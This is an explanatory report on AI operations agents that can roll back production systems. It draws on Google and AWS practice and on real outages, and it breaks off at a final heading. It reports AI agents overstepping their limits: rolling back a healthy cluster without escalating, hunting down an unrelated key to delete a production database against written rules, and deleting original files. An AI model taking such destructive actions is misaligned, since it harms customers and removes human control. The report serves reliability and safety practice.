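# AI operations agents that can roll back production systems: how acting without asking causes outages, and how to prevent it

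## How an operations agent detects, decides and acts

An AI operations agent is software that uses an AI model to monitor a running computer system, diagnose problems and change the system to fix them. Many such agents can perform a rollback, which returns software, configuration or data to an earlier version. Companies let software start rollbacks because they end many outages quickly. But an agent can also start a rollback when it mistakes a healthy but unfamiliar state for a fault, and that rollback may cause an outage.

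### Running a service

A production system is the copy of a system that real users depend on, as opposed to the copies engineers use for development and testing. A shop's payment service, for example, typically runs on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. Engineers change the service often, and each change, called a deployment, puts a new version of the software or its configuration on the machines.

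Engineers can't see directly whether such a system is healthy, so they make it emit telemetry, which consists of metrics (numbers over time), logs (records of single events) and traces (the path of one request through many components). Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on reliability, recommends four metrics before all others: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to capacity. When a metric crosses a limit, monitoring software sends an alert. Urgent alerts go to the phone of the on-call engineer, who is on duty to answer alerts and decide on repairs. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users touch directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones.

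*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes how on-call engineers first stop the harm to users, often before they know what broke, and then look for the cause. An action meant to end a fault is called a remediation, and Google's engineers choose from a short, fixed list: move traffic elsewhere, roll back, restart, or add capacity. An agent that acts before the cause is clear is therefore following normal practice among engineers.

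### The agent's loop

An operations agent takes over some or all of this work, in a loop of six steps.

The agent first reads the telemetry and compares it with a baseline, the range that it treats as normal. Suppose a payment cluster usually runs at 20 to 40 per cent of its processing capacity at three in the morning, and tonight it runs at 85. A detector turns that gap into an anomaly score, which measures how far current readings are from the baseline. If the score passes a threshold, an automatic response starts. A score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that tonight looks very different from the nights on record, not that a fault is 87 per cent likely.

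The agent next diagnoses the problem, which requires more information than the score. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated incident in which Google's Gemini model, connected to operations tools through a command line, fetched the details of the alert, looked for measurements that had changed together and searched the logs for unusual patterns. It then chose a restart as the remediation that matched the symptoms. The on-call engineer read and approved the plan, and the software executed it.

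The restart failed, as the model found in the last step, when it checked the result. It noticed that the job was the only one failing on machines where other jobs were healthy, which suggested a fault in the job's own program or configuration. In under two minutes it traced the fault to a logic error in a recent configuration change and drafted a correction for the engineer to review. Google staff built this incident as a demonstration, so it shows that a competent agent can recover from a wrong first choice with little delay, but not how often such agents are right.

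Google also runs an agent of this kind, AI Operator, on live alerts. *AI in SRE* (short for site reliability engineering, Google's name for this work), by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the agent investigates several hypotheses in parallel, picks a remediation and then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, the loop ends; if not, the agent investigates again. When it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it escalates by handing the decision and the evidence it has gathered to a human.

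A cleared alert doesn't prove that a rollback worked, though, because some unusual loads end on their own. An agent that rolled something back in the meantime would still record a success.

### Rules, detectors and language models

Three rather different kinds of software can perform these steps, and people often speak of all of them as "automation".

The oldest approach is the fixed rule. AWS's *Gradual deployments in Amazon ECS with linear and canary strategies* describes one in which an engineer attaches an alarm to a deployment, and the deployment rolls back if the alarm goes off. By design, the rule does not diagnose the problem. AWS's *Implement automatic rollbacks for failed deployments* recommends rolling back to protect customers even before anyone has established that the new version is to blame. This is a reasonable gamble because the rule applies during a deployment, when there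 is a fresh change to suspect and a recent version to go back to.

A statistical anomaly detector replaces the fixed limit with a baseline learned from past behaviour. Malesevic and Heiser explain in *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion to the white paper, that Google wants this because its cloud customers run such different workloads that no single limit fits them all. Agents therefore collect signals and pass them to a time-series forecasting model such as TimesFM, and departures from regular behaviour raise an alert. The detector cannot determine why measurements changed, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues concede that monitoring can easily mistake a new feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic for a failure.

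In Google's older handbook, *Monitoring Distributed Systems* advises against "magic" systems that learn their own thresholds and, outside narrow security work, against alerting anyone merely because "something seems a bit weird". A bad alert then woke an engineer unnecessarily. In the setup Malesevic and Heiser describe, the detector sends alerts to autonomous handlers that can change the system, so a weak signal can have much larger consequences.

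An agent built on a language model handles diagnosis and choice, the middle of the loop, and can also call the tools and interpret the result. It can read logs, written procedures and reports of past incidents, and it can try combinations that no engineer wrote into a rule. It is also less predictable, since it may reason differently each time it receives the same input. Malesevic and Heiser see no need to replace conventional automation that already works. In practice, one system may well combine a detector that produces a score, a rule that compares the score with a threshold, and a language model that handles the steps after that.

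### Five levels of autonomy

Installations differ in how much of the loop runs without a person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the possibilities into five levels.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves the remediation | Carries it out | Directs a sequence of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
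| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for rollbacks because at L3 the agent no longer needs human approval. Google confines L3 to specific, well-defined scenarios and bounded actions, and leaves novel situations to people. At L4 the agent may try one remediation after another and undo those that make things worse. AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. One agent can therefore work at different levels depending on the action and the situation.

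### Patil's rollback scenario

A May 2026 VentureBeat article by Sayali Patil, an infrastructure and product specialist who has worked at Cisco and Splunk, opens with an agent that monitors production for anomalies and is allowed to respond to them. Late one night, it detects an anomaly score of 0.87 across a cluster, above its threshold of 0.75. The agent has access to the rollback service and permission to roll the cluster back. It does so, and the rollback causes a four-hour outage.

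The unusual load came from a scheduled batch job (a program that processes many tasks in one run at a set time), not from a fault. The agent had never encountered that job before.

Patil adds a sample log entry, stamped 02:47 on 30 March 2026. It records three steps: the agent observed a score of 0.87, reasoned that the score exceeded the threshold, and called the rollback tool. A further field shows that the agent had only 62 per cent of the information it should have had, and another that it did not escalate. Patil does not explain how the rollback took the service down, nor does she mention any recent deployment that a rollback might sensibly have undone. (A rollback can harm a healthy system in several ways, for instance by pairing old software with newer data.)

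She introduces all this with "Here is a scenario" and names no company. Within a day or so, it was circulating as news. *AI Agent Outage Exposes Systemic Testing Gaps* begins with "Breaking" and places the outage "this week". Mobaxterm and Casinoindex both published that text on 10 May, with time stamps identical to the second. A different version, *AI Agents Acting on False Alarms*, states that the scenario "is not hypothetical". Weber calls it "a recent incident" in *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently — and wrongly*, and the site's biography describes Weber as an "AI editorial agent".

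These retellings add no evidence. The score, the threshold, the batch job and the four hours all come from Patil's article, and no retelling adds a company, a date or a customer who noticed. Two of them quote experts who do not appear in her article, and some of the quotations are her own sentences. For example, Patil wrote "The agents weren't broken. The system-level behavior was the problem" as a comment on an academic paper, but one retelling attributes it to a co-author of that paper and another to the paper itself. Something similar may have happened somewhere, but the scenario cannot count as a documented outage.

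Patil does write that she has watched a related failure happen. In VentureBeat's *AI agents are quietly generating chaos engineering failures enterprises don't track yet*, also from May 2026, she describes an agent that detected a slow service and restarted it. At the time, other services were at peak traffic, a shared pool of database connections was 87 per cent full, and a database was rebuilding an index. The restart set off a rush of requests to the recovering service, and the problem spread. She again names no company, so outsiders can't check the details.

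### Four decisions in one rollback

The scenario is still a useful illustration because a single rollback involves four separate decisions, each with its own remedy.

The detector correctly scored the load as unusual, at 0.87, but the system treated that score as sufficient evidence of a fault. The sample log has no diagnosis step, and its one line of recorded reasoning only restates the comparison that a fixed rule would have made. Patil holds that the model behaved as trained and that the failure lay in the testing, and she uses the scenario to argue for a test that scores how far an agent strays from its intended behaviour. This judgement is rather lenient on the model, because looking for other explanations of the score is the main thing a language model could have added here.

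The agent was also allowed to use the rollback service. Somebody had put the service inside its permission boundary, the set of actions and targets that an agent's credentials technically permit, presumably with real faults in mind. Granting that permission made rollbacks possible, but it could not settle in advance whether a rollback at 02:47 made sense.

The job was scheduled, so a record of it must have existed before it ran, yet neither the agent nor any person compared the alert with the list of expected work. Patil blames the missing 38 per cent of context but does not say whether this included the schedule. An agent with complete telemetry and no access to the schedule could have made the same mistake.

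Finally, the agent rolled back without asking anyone. At Google's L2, a person would have had to approve the rollback, and even at L3, the agent should have referred a load it had never seen to a human as a novel situation. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* similarly recommends that software handle whatever needs only a robotic response and that people handle problems nobody has seen before. A person might have recognised the job, but asking would not have guaranteed a better outcome. *Being On-Call* warns that engineers under stress fall back on habit and may blame a new alert on the last known cause, so someone woken before three in the morning could have approved the rollback after only a glance.

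### The case for acting without asking

Asking a person takes little effort, but some teams let an agent act without asking because every minute spent waiting for an answer during a real fault prolongs the outage, and busy services can tolerate little downtime.

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) works through an example from Google. A service that promises 99.99 per cent availability may be down for 53 minutes a year. The example reserves 26 of those minutes for failures in five other services it depends on, leaving 27. It assumes one complete outage a year and three partial ones, each affecting a fifth of the service, which is equivalent to 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 complete outages. That allows about 17 minutes per complete outage. Monitoring takes two minutes to detect the fault and the on-call engineer takes five, nearly a third of the total, to start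 work, which leaves ten for the remediation.

Treynor and colleagues conclude that if a person has to switch users to a backup, the service has probably exceeded its allowed downtime by the time that person is online. Similarly, Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes AWS engineer Clare Liguori as saying in 2021 that when a deployment causes a problem, the rollback is usually under way before the on-call engineer has logged in.

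The argument is sound for real faults, but Treynor and colleagues recommend automatic rollbacks only as a system matures and its operators gain confidence that their monitoring detects problems. Patil's agent acted before anyone had good reason for that confidence. The four-hour outage (240 minutes) exceeded four years of allowed downtime for a service like the one in the example. If acting without asking saves five minutes in each real outage, the agent would need 48 correct rollbacks, in equally widespread outages, to offset the downtime from that one mistake.

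## What documented outages show

Patil's four-hour outage is hypothetical, so evidence about harmful automatic repairs has to come from real systems. The clearest reports concern automation much older than language models. They describe false remediations, which are repairs that fail or make matters worse. In several of these reports, the software acted on a system that was busy or changing but not broken. Fewer reports cover AI agents, and the people involved disagree on important points.

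### GitHub's database failovers, September 2012

GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept its main data in a database spread over three servers. One active server did most of the work while the others stood by. Management software ran health checks, short automatic tests of whether a server still responds properly. If the active server failed them, the software could perform a failover, moving the active role to another server without asking anyone. GitHub had set up this arrangement less than a month earlier.

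On Monday 10 September, engineers started a migration, a change to the structure of the database. According to GitHub (2012), it put more load on the database than the operations team had seen in earlier migrations of this kind, and the active server failed its health checks. The failover software moved the active role to a second server and stopped the database on the first. But the second server's cache was cold, meaning its memory did not yet hold the data the site requested most often. The server slowed down under ordinary traffic and failed its health checks too, so the software moved the role back. An engineer then switched off all health checks and automatic failovers, and the site slowly recovered as the cache filled.

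To decide correctly whether to fail over, a person would have needed to know that a migration was running and that the replacement server was not ready for full traffic. GitHub writes that if anyone had asked its operations team, the answer would have been "a resounding no". Staff wrote that after the outage, when the right answer was obvious, but they had started the migration themselves, so they had at least one good reason to doubt the health checks.

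Switching the automation off also did harm. While it was off, the standby server didn't start copying data from the new active one, and on Tuesday morning a developer noticed wrong query results. When the engineer tried to switch the automation back on, the management software crashed and the three servers split into two groups that each tried to choose an active server. An out-of-date server held the role for seven minutes, during which outsiders could reach 16 private projects. Staff then powered it off, which took down the whole site. Over the two days, the site was down for 1 hour and 46 minutes and severely degraded for another hour.

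Afterwards, GitHub changed the configuration so that only operations staff could start a failover of the main database. It still considered automatic failover an excellent strategy in many other situations. It also began looking for ways to fill a standby server's cache in advance.

Yoshinori Matsunobu, who wrote a failover tool for the same kind of database, commented on the outage within days in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care* (2012). He advised against starting a failover because a server has too many connections, and against repeating a failover. He knew of cases where heavy load had triggered one failover after another, each time onto a server with a colder cache. A failover helps when a server is dead, but if the server is overloaded, the next one receives the same load. GitHub's *Recent Load Balancer Problems* describes a similar, earlier problem in another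 part of its system, where spikes in load made health checks time out repeatedly while the services behind them were working correctly.

GitHub staff made a comparable mistake during the same outage. As traffic to the company's separate status page surged, they raised the number of processes serving it from 8 to 90. The processes used up all the connections that the page's small database allowed, and more of them crashed.

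### Reddit's autoscaler, August 2016

Reddit's autoscaler, software that adds and removes servers as demand changes, could shut servers down without approval. It used a coordination service called ZooKeeper to determine which servers were healthy. On 11 August 2016, before migrating ZooKeeper, staff disabled the autoscaler by hand as a precaution. A package manager, which keeps software and settings in a prescribed state, detected the change and reversed it. The autoscaler then read half-migrated data and shut down many application and caching servers within 16 seconds.

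This sequence comes from a post by the leader of Reddit's infrastructure team, which *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* quotes and summarises. The Register (2016) reported that the package manager switched ZooKeeper itself back on, but Reddit identified the autoscaler as the program that removed the servers.

The package manager had, in effect, performed a rollback. It restored a setting's earlier value because the new one did not match its records, even though a person had changed the setting for a good reason. Anyone who knew about the migration would have left the setting alone. Once the autoscaler began shutting things down, nobody could have intervened before it finished.

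Educative's *Outage Amplification* reports that Reddit was down for about 90 minutes and degraded for another 90, partly because the replacement caching servers started empty. Educative's *Automation Goes Really Fast* compares this with an AWS outage in which a tool removed too much capacity too quickly. AWS then slowed the tool down and prevented it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity. Such a limit would have helped at Reddit because it doesn't depend on the health data being right.

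### AWS, October 2025

Two false remediations of different kinds occurred during the outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes both in detail.

The outage began in DNS, the directory that lists the addresses where other computers can reach DynamoDB, AWS's database service. One program regularly writes a new plan for this directory, and three independent copies of a second program apply the plans. Before it starts, each copy checks once that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one copy was unusually slow, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another copy had already installed a much newer plan there. The slow copy's check was no longer valid, so it overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which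 removed every address for the service.

Here too, software had replaced a working configuration with an earlier version, this time by accident. To prevent this, a person would have needed to know which configuration was active at the moment of the change, not several minutes before. The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers restored it by hand. DynamoDB's errors lasted from 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM. AWS disabled both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against wrong plans.

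The second false remediation followed from the disruption. Hours later, newly started servers were still waiting for their network settings when a health-check system brought some of them into service too early. Checks began to fail on healthy load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, and on the healthy servers behind them. The system was allowed to remove anything that failed a check, so it removed this equipment, then restored it when the next check succeeded.

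These changes back and forth overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole availability zones (separate groups of data centres) out of service. Applications without enough capacity elsewhere had connection errors. To interpret the failed checks correctly, a person would have needed to know that the new servers had no network settings yet, so the failures were weak evidence of faulty equipment.

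The errors began at 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched automatic failover off, and all the healthy capacity returned to service. AWS states that this resolved the connection errors, although it officially dates the end of the disruption to 2:09 PM, when the engineers switched failover back on.

Some of the damage took longer to undo. From 7:04 AM, the failed health checks also caused automation to shut down servers that AWS's Lambda service needed to run customers' programs. Engineers could return a load balancer to the directory in one step, but they had to replace these servers, and AWS was having trouble starting new ones at the time. Lambda didn't have enough capacity again until 11:27.

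AWS kept automatic failover but announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. GitHub had stopped using automatic failover for its database. The difference is reasonable, since a load balancer has many interchangeable parts and can lose a few by mistake, whereas GitHub had only one active database.

### Railway's abuse rule, February 2026

A more recent case shows how a fixed rule can pass its tests and still shut down healthy systems. Railway, a company that runs its customers' applications and databases, uses automation to stop customers who abuse the service. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) gives a full timeline for 11 February 2026.

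Engineers had found a new pattern of abuse that morning and written a rule to detect it. At 12:35 UTC they did a dry run, which shows what an action would change without changing anything, and the rule identified abusers correctly. At 14:33 they began letting it act, in stages. It also matched legitimate programs, including databases, signalled them to shut down and left them unable to restart. About 3 per cent of the platform's services were affected. A person reviewing the list of matches would have had to recognise ordinary customer software that resembled the abusive kind.

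Engineers noticed the shutdowns after 14 minutes and reversed the rule nine minutes later, at 14:56. But full recovery took more than three and a half hours longer, until 18:31, partly because so many services restarting at once slowed the platform down. Meanwhile, Railway's dashboard still showed some of the stopped services as active.

Railway then decided to test such rules against a wider range of common software, monitor them for longer, introduce them to one tier of customers at a time and protect known legitimate types of program. The source doesn't explain why the dry run missed the false alarms.

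### Kiro and Cost Explorer, December 2025

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, can make changes as well as suggest them. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The outage became widely known two months later, when the Financial Times reported it and Amazon disputed the report.

People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to Reuters, that engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, that the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior Amazon employee, quoted in The Stack, told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The employee described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

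Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job, was misconfigured, and that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Amazon also says that the interruption was brief, that no customer enquired about it, and that the claim of a second AWS outage is entirely false. A spokesperson's statement in The Decoder (2026) adds that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), changes normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro was working with its operator's permissions.

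Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has described the issue that Kiro was supposed to resolve or the information it had. The 13-hour figure and the deletion come from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention either. A person would presumably have needed to know that customers were using the environment and how long it would take to rebuild, but without a technical report this is a guess. Amazon does confirm that it added safeguards, including a requirement that a colleague review access to production.

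The two accounts are largely compatible. Overly broad access controls explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon's comparison with any other tool would be convincing if an engineer had asked for the deletion, because Kiro would then have carried out a bad instruction. If the engineer only asked Kiro to fix something, Kiro chose the remedy. Amazon could settle this by publishing the request, but has not. A separate story that an AI agent deleted hundreds of AWS instances (rented virtual machines) in January 2026 has no known first-hand source, so it can't count as evidence.

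In March, Amazon published a second correction, about outages of its online shop. Quinn (2026) reports in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company acknowledged that in one outage an engineer had followed wrong advice from an AI tool, which had drawn on outdated internal documents. Having a person between the tool and the system did not prevent the outage, because the engineer trusted the advice.

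### PocketOS, April 2026

The best documented case of harm by an AI agent happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, again Railway, both published accounts, which agree on the central facts.

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a login or key that did not match. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* recounts that the agent set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's data. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the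 production database in nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. A person asked to confirm the deletion would have needed to know that the volume belonged to production, not staging. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a language model generates such text after the fact from the same conversation.

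Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written rules against destructive actions. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane's conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt contains the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It makes some actions less likely, but the hosting company's system carries out whatever a valid key permits. Crane therefore wants that system to enforce the restrictions, so that a model can't ignore them.

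Railway largely accepted this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent directly by a program deleted the data immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours in both cases. It also delays the deletion of backups and has promised to make clearer how much access each key gives.

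The accounts differ on two points. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a key to one project or task. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, though none could be limited to a single operation, and concedes that the website made it easy to create a key with more access than the work required. Crane also reported that the backups had disappeared with the volume, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. Railway says the backups only looked unavailable and that it kept other copies elsewhere for disaster recovery.

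On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars that PocketOS's customers, which are rental firms, could no longer find in their records. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payments and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced this on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

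PocketOS's agent was a coding agent and was not watching production for faults. A post on Railway's support forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, describes something closer to an operations agent. In it, johanstivenrengifo complains that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, replaced the database with a new one and deleted the disk that held the data. This is only one customer's account, and Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review.

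### Reports from autumn 2026

More recent reports add deletions, but no rollback of a healthy system by an AI agent.

In September, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* covered a developer who had told a coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent followed 614 links back to the originals and deleted 48,218 original files in under two minutes. As at PocketOS, an action meant for a test copy reached live data. The story is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

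An agent also reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's unnamed sources for this, while the broadcaster, TV4, attributes the loss to "the human factor". As with Kiro, unnamed sources blame the agent while the organisation blames people, and no technical report is available to settle which is right.

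The largest outage among the autumn reports disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. Microsoft ruled out an AI agent as the cause, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*

### How close the cases come to Patil's scenario

No operator is known to have published a report of an AI agent rolling back a healthy production system. Each documented case matches only part of this scenario.

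| Case | Did an AI agent choose the action? | Was the target healthy? | What the software did | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2012 | No | Working, but overloaded | Failover to an unprepared server | Operator |
| Reddit, 2016 | No | Yes | Reversed a setting, then shut down servers | Operator |
| AWS directory, 2025 | No | Yes | Replaced a new configuration with an old one | Operator |
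| AWS health checks, 2025 | No | Yes | Removed working capacity | Operator |
| Kiro, 2025 | Yes, according to staff | Unknown | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Amazon confirms only the interruption |
| Railway's abuse rule, 2026 | No | Yes | Shut down customers' programs | Operator |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes | Yes, though staging had a fault | Deleted a database | Customer and host |

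The older cases leave little doubt that automation can mistake a healthy state for a fault and cause an outage by responding to it. GitHub's outage is the closest example. A check failed under an unusual but legitimate load, and the automatic response made matters worse. The Reddit and AWS outages show that returning a working configuration to an earlier version can also start a serious outage. None of these failures required a language model, so a better model won't solve the problem if the same checks still trigger the same actions.

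In the PocketOS incident, an agent built on a leading model chose a destructive remedy for a minor fault, looked for a way to carry it out and acted against written instructions. The incident does not show how an operations agent would interpret an unusual load. The PocketOS agent misjudged which system its command would affect, whereas Patil's agent misjudges whether anything is wrong. An agent might be good at one of these judgements and bad at the other.

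The absence of a public report is only weak evidence that such a rollback has never happened. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant impact on customers, and the Cost Explorer interruption is very unlikely to have qualified. The public learned of it from a newspaper, and of the PocketOS incident from an angry founder. Agents that can carry out repairs are on sale. ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’* describes an agent from PagerDuty, an alerting software company, that is meant to automate remediation.

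But few agents may yet have had the opportunity. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, to have agents respond first to every alert and call a person only when the agents fail. Tane doubts that most teams will do it. Hochstein compares such agents to the automatic controls that keep a system healthy. He expects agents to fail in strange ways because he considers them the most complex software people have ever built. The outages at GitHub, Reddit and AWS give his prediction some support, since much simpler controls caused them.

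Published reports also omit nearly all the mistakes that did no visible harm, such as an unnecessary rollback that the agent recorded as a success, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents mistake a healthy state for a fault. To measure that, an operator would also have to review the rollbacks recorded as successes and check whether each one was needed.

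## What a rollback can break, and how to carry one out safely

An unnecessary rollback is risky even if the earlier version worked well when it was last in use. A rollback replaces only the software, configuration or data it targets. The traffic, neighbouring services, running jobs and the rest of the system stay as they are, and the old version may never have run alongside them in their current state. A rollback is therefore another deployment, and usually a hurried one. Engineers accept the risk when the current version is failing, but rolling back a healthy system carries the same risk with no benefit.

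### Five ways a rollback causes harm

The best-known problem with rollbacks is that the old version of the software may not be able to read data the new version saved. For example, a new version of a shop's software might store addresses in a format the old version doesn't recognize. freeCodeCamp's *How to Manage Blue-Green Deployments on AWS ECS with Database Migrations* warns that this leads to errors or corrupted data. It adds that some database changes, such as removing a column, are hard to reverse.

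*Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026), a set of conference slides by an OpenAI engineer, gives an example in which rolling back a deployment makes errors worse. Errors climb halfway through the deployment, while old and new copies of a program share one cache. The new copies write entries in a format the old copies can't read, so all the errors come from the old version. Rolling back adds more old copies while the new entries are still in the cache. If half the copies were old before the rollback and all of them are old afterwards, roughly twice as many reads fail. An agent that rolls back whenever errors rise during a deployment would make this mistake, but one that first counted the errors by version could avoid it.

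Rollbacks can also reduce capacity, because changing a program's version usually means restarting it, and it can't serve anyone while it restarts. A cluster of 20 machines that is 85 per cent busy has enough work for 17, so a rollback that restarts four at a time leaves it one machine short. The restarted programs also begin with empty caches, which slowed the recoveries at GitHub and Reddit. If each machine's cache normally answers 90 per cent of its reads and passes the rest to a database, four empty caches out of 20 raise the load on that database to 2.8 times its usual level.

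Restarting one service can disrupt many others. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) explains that a restart interrupts requests in progress, and the services that sent them retry, adding to the load. In records of real traffic at Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. These counts are one way to measure an action's blast radius, the share of services or users it can affect if it is wrong.

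A rollback may also leave incompatible versions running together. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) lists program images, configuration files, database schemas (definitions of how data is laid out) and secrets such as passwords as parts of a release, all of which have to match. If a rollback restores the earlier program but not the earlier configuration, that combination may never have been run before. Similarly, if the payment service uses a function that exists only in the newest version of the accounts service, rolling back accounts will break payments.

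Teams usually can't avoid such mixtures by changing everything at once. *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems* (2024) points out that data and code often sit on separate machines, so teams upgrade them in small steps, for instance by adding a database column before deploying the code that uses it. A rollback has to undo these steps in reverse order, which an agent can't determine if it has only the previous version number.

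Returning to the last version known to be good also removes any bug fixes and security patches released since then, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code.) With five changes a day, going back two days to remove one bad change removes nine others. Google expects AI to quadruple the pace of development, and at that pace the same rollback would remove 39 others. A missing security patch may not show up in the telemetry until someone exploits the flaw it fixed.

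Google's answer is to switch off the faulty feature through a configuration setting, or to have AI write a small patch for the fault. The switch seems safer because it affects only that feature, but it only works if developers built it in beforehand. A patch written during an outage is new code that has had little testing, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report no results for this approach.

Finally, a rollback can cut off a running job. A web request takes a fraction of a second and the user can repeat it, but a batch job may run for hours and stops wherever it is when its machine restarts. By then, it may have had effects outside the system, such as payments or messages to users, which Bindschaedler treats as irreversible for that reason. The job can resume only if its developers made it record its progress.

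### An illustration: the payout job

Patil doesn't explain how her rollback took the service down, so the following invented case shows one way it could have happened. Only the score, the time, the scheduled job and the four hours come from her article.

A payment company serves 600,000 merchants. One afternoon it deploys version 42 of its software, which stores merchants' balances in a new format and fixes a security flaw. At 02:00 the next morning, a monthly job begins to pay the merchants what the company owes them. For each merchant, the job sends the money to a bank and saves the new balance. It handles 5,000 merchants a minute and should finish at 04:00.

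By 02:47 the job has paid 235,000 merchants. The agent has never seen this load, calculates an anomaly score of 0.87 and rolls the whole cluster back to version 41. The restarts kill the job, so the load drops, the score returns to normal and the alert clears. The agent therefore records a success.

But version 41 can't read the 235,000 balances in the new format. It treats them as missing and writes a new balance, starting from zero, whenever one of these merchants makes a sale. The security flaw is also back. Merchants begin to complain, and the on-call engineer returns the cluster to version 42 within minutes, but this doesn't restore the overwritten balances. The engineer also can't start the job again, because it would pay 235,000 merchants twice. The company suspends payments while staff compare its records with the bank's, and reopens at 06:47.

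In this case, the engineer easily reversed the rollback but not its effects. An agent's designers need to estimate reversibility (how completely and quickly someone can undo an action) for the effects as well as for the version switch. Bindschaedler sorts repairs into four types: those that software can safely repeat, those with an automatic opposite, those that need a specially prepared counter-action, and those that nobody can undo. He puts configuration rollback in the third type, while Patil calls her agent's rollback irreversible. Neither label fits every rollback. Undoing a release that changed the colour of a button is trivial, unlike undoing version 42 in the middle of the payout job.

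### Preparing releases that can go back

The most useful precaution is to check, before the agent is involved, that each deployment can be rolled back safely. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* explains that the company explicitly checks each deployment both forward and backward because rollback problems are hard to find by reading code or design documents. It also recommends making risky changes in two phases.

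Its example is a service that needs to switch its data format from XML to JSON. The first release can read both formats but still writes XML. Once every server runs that release, a second one starts writing JSON. If the second release fails, the service returns to the first, which can read both formats. Going back two releases would still be dangerous, because the original version reads only XML. An agent therefore needs a list of versions that are safe to return to, since the last version that worked is not always safe.

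AWS's *Best Practices for Managing Data Synchronization and Schema Changes* recommends separating database schema changes from code changes, so that the old version of the code can still use the data. freeCodeCamp describes a method in which engineers add a new column beside the old one, keep both while either version might need them, and remove the old column last. Rolling back is no longer safe after that removal, so someone has to tell the agent when it happens.

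Companies can also keep the old version running for a while after a deployment. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* compares two kinds of deployment. If new copies gradually replace the old ones, a rollback has to start the old ones again, which takes time during an outage. In a blue/green deployment, the old version (blue) keeps running alongside the new one (green) for a set period, and a rollback only redirects the traffic. This largely avoids the loss of capacity but requires running two environments. It doesn't protect data, because both versions usually share a database. In the illustration, a blue/green rollback would have led to the unreadable balances even faster.

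### Carrying out the rollback: Google's actuation service

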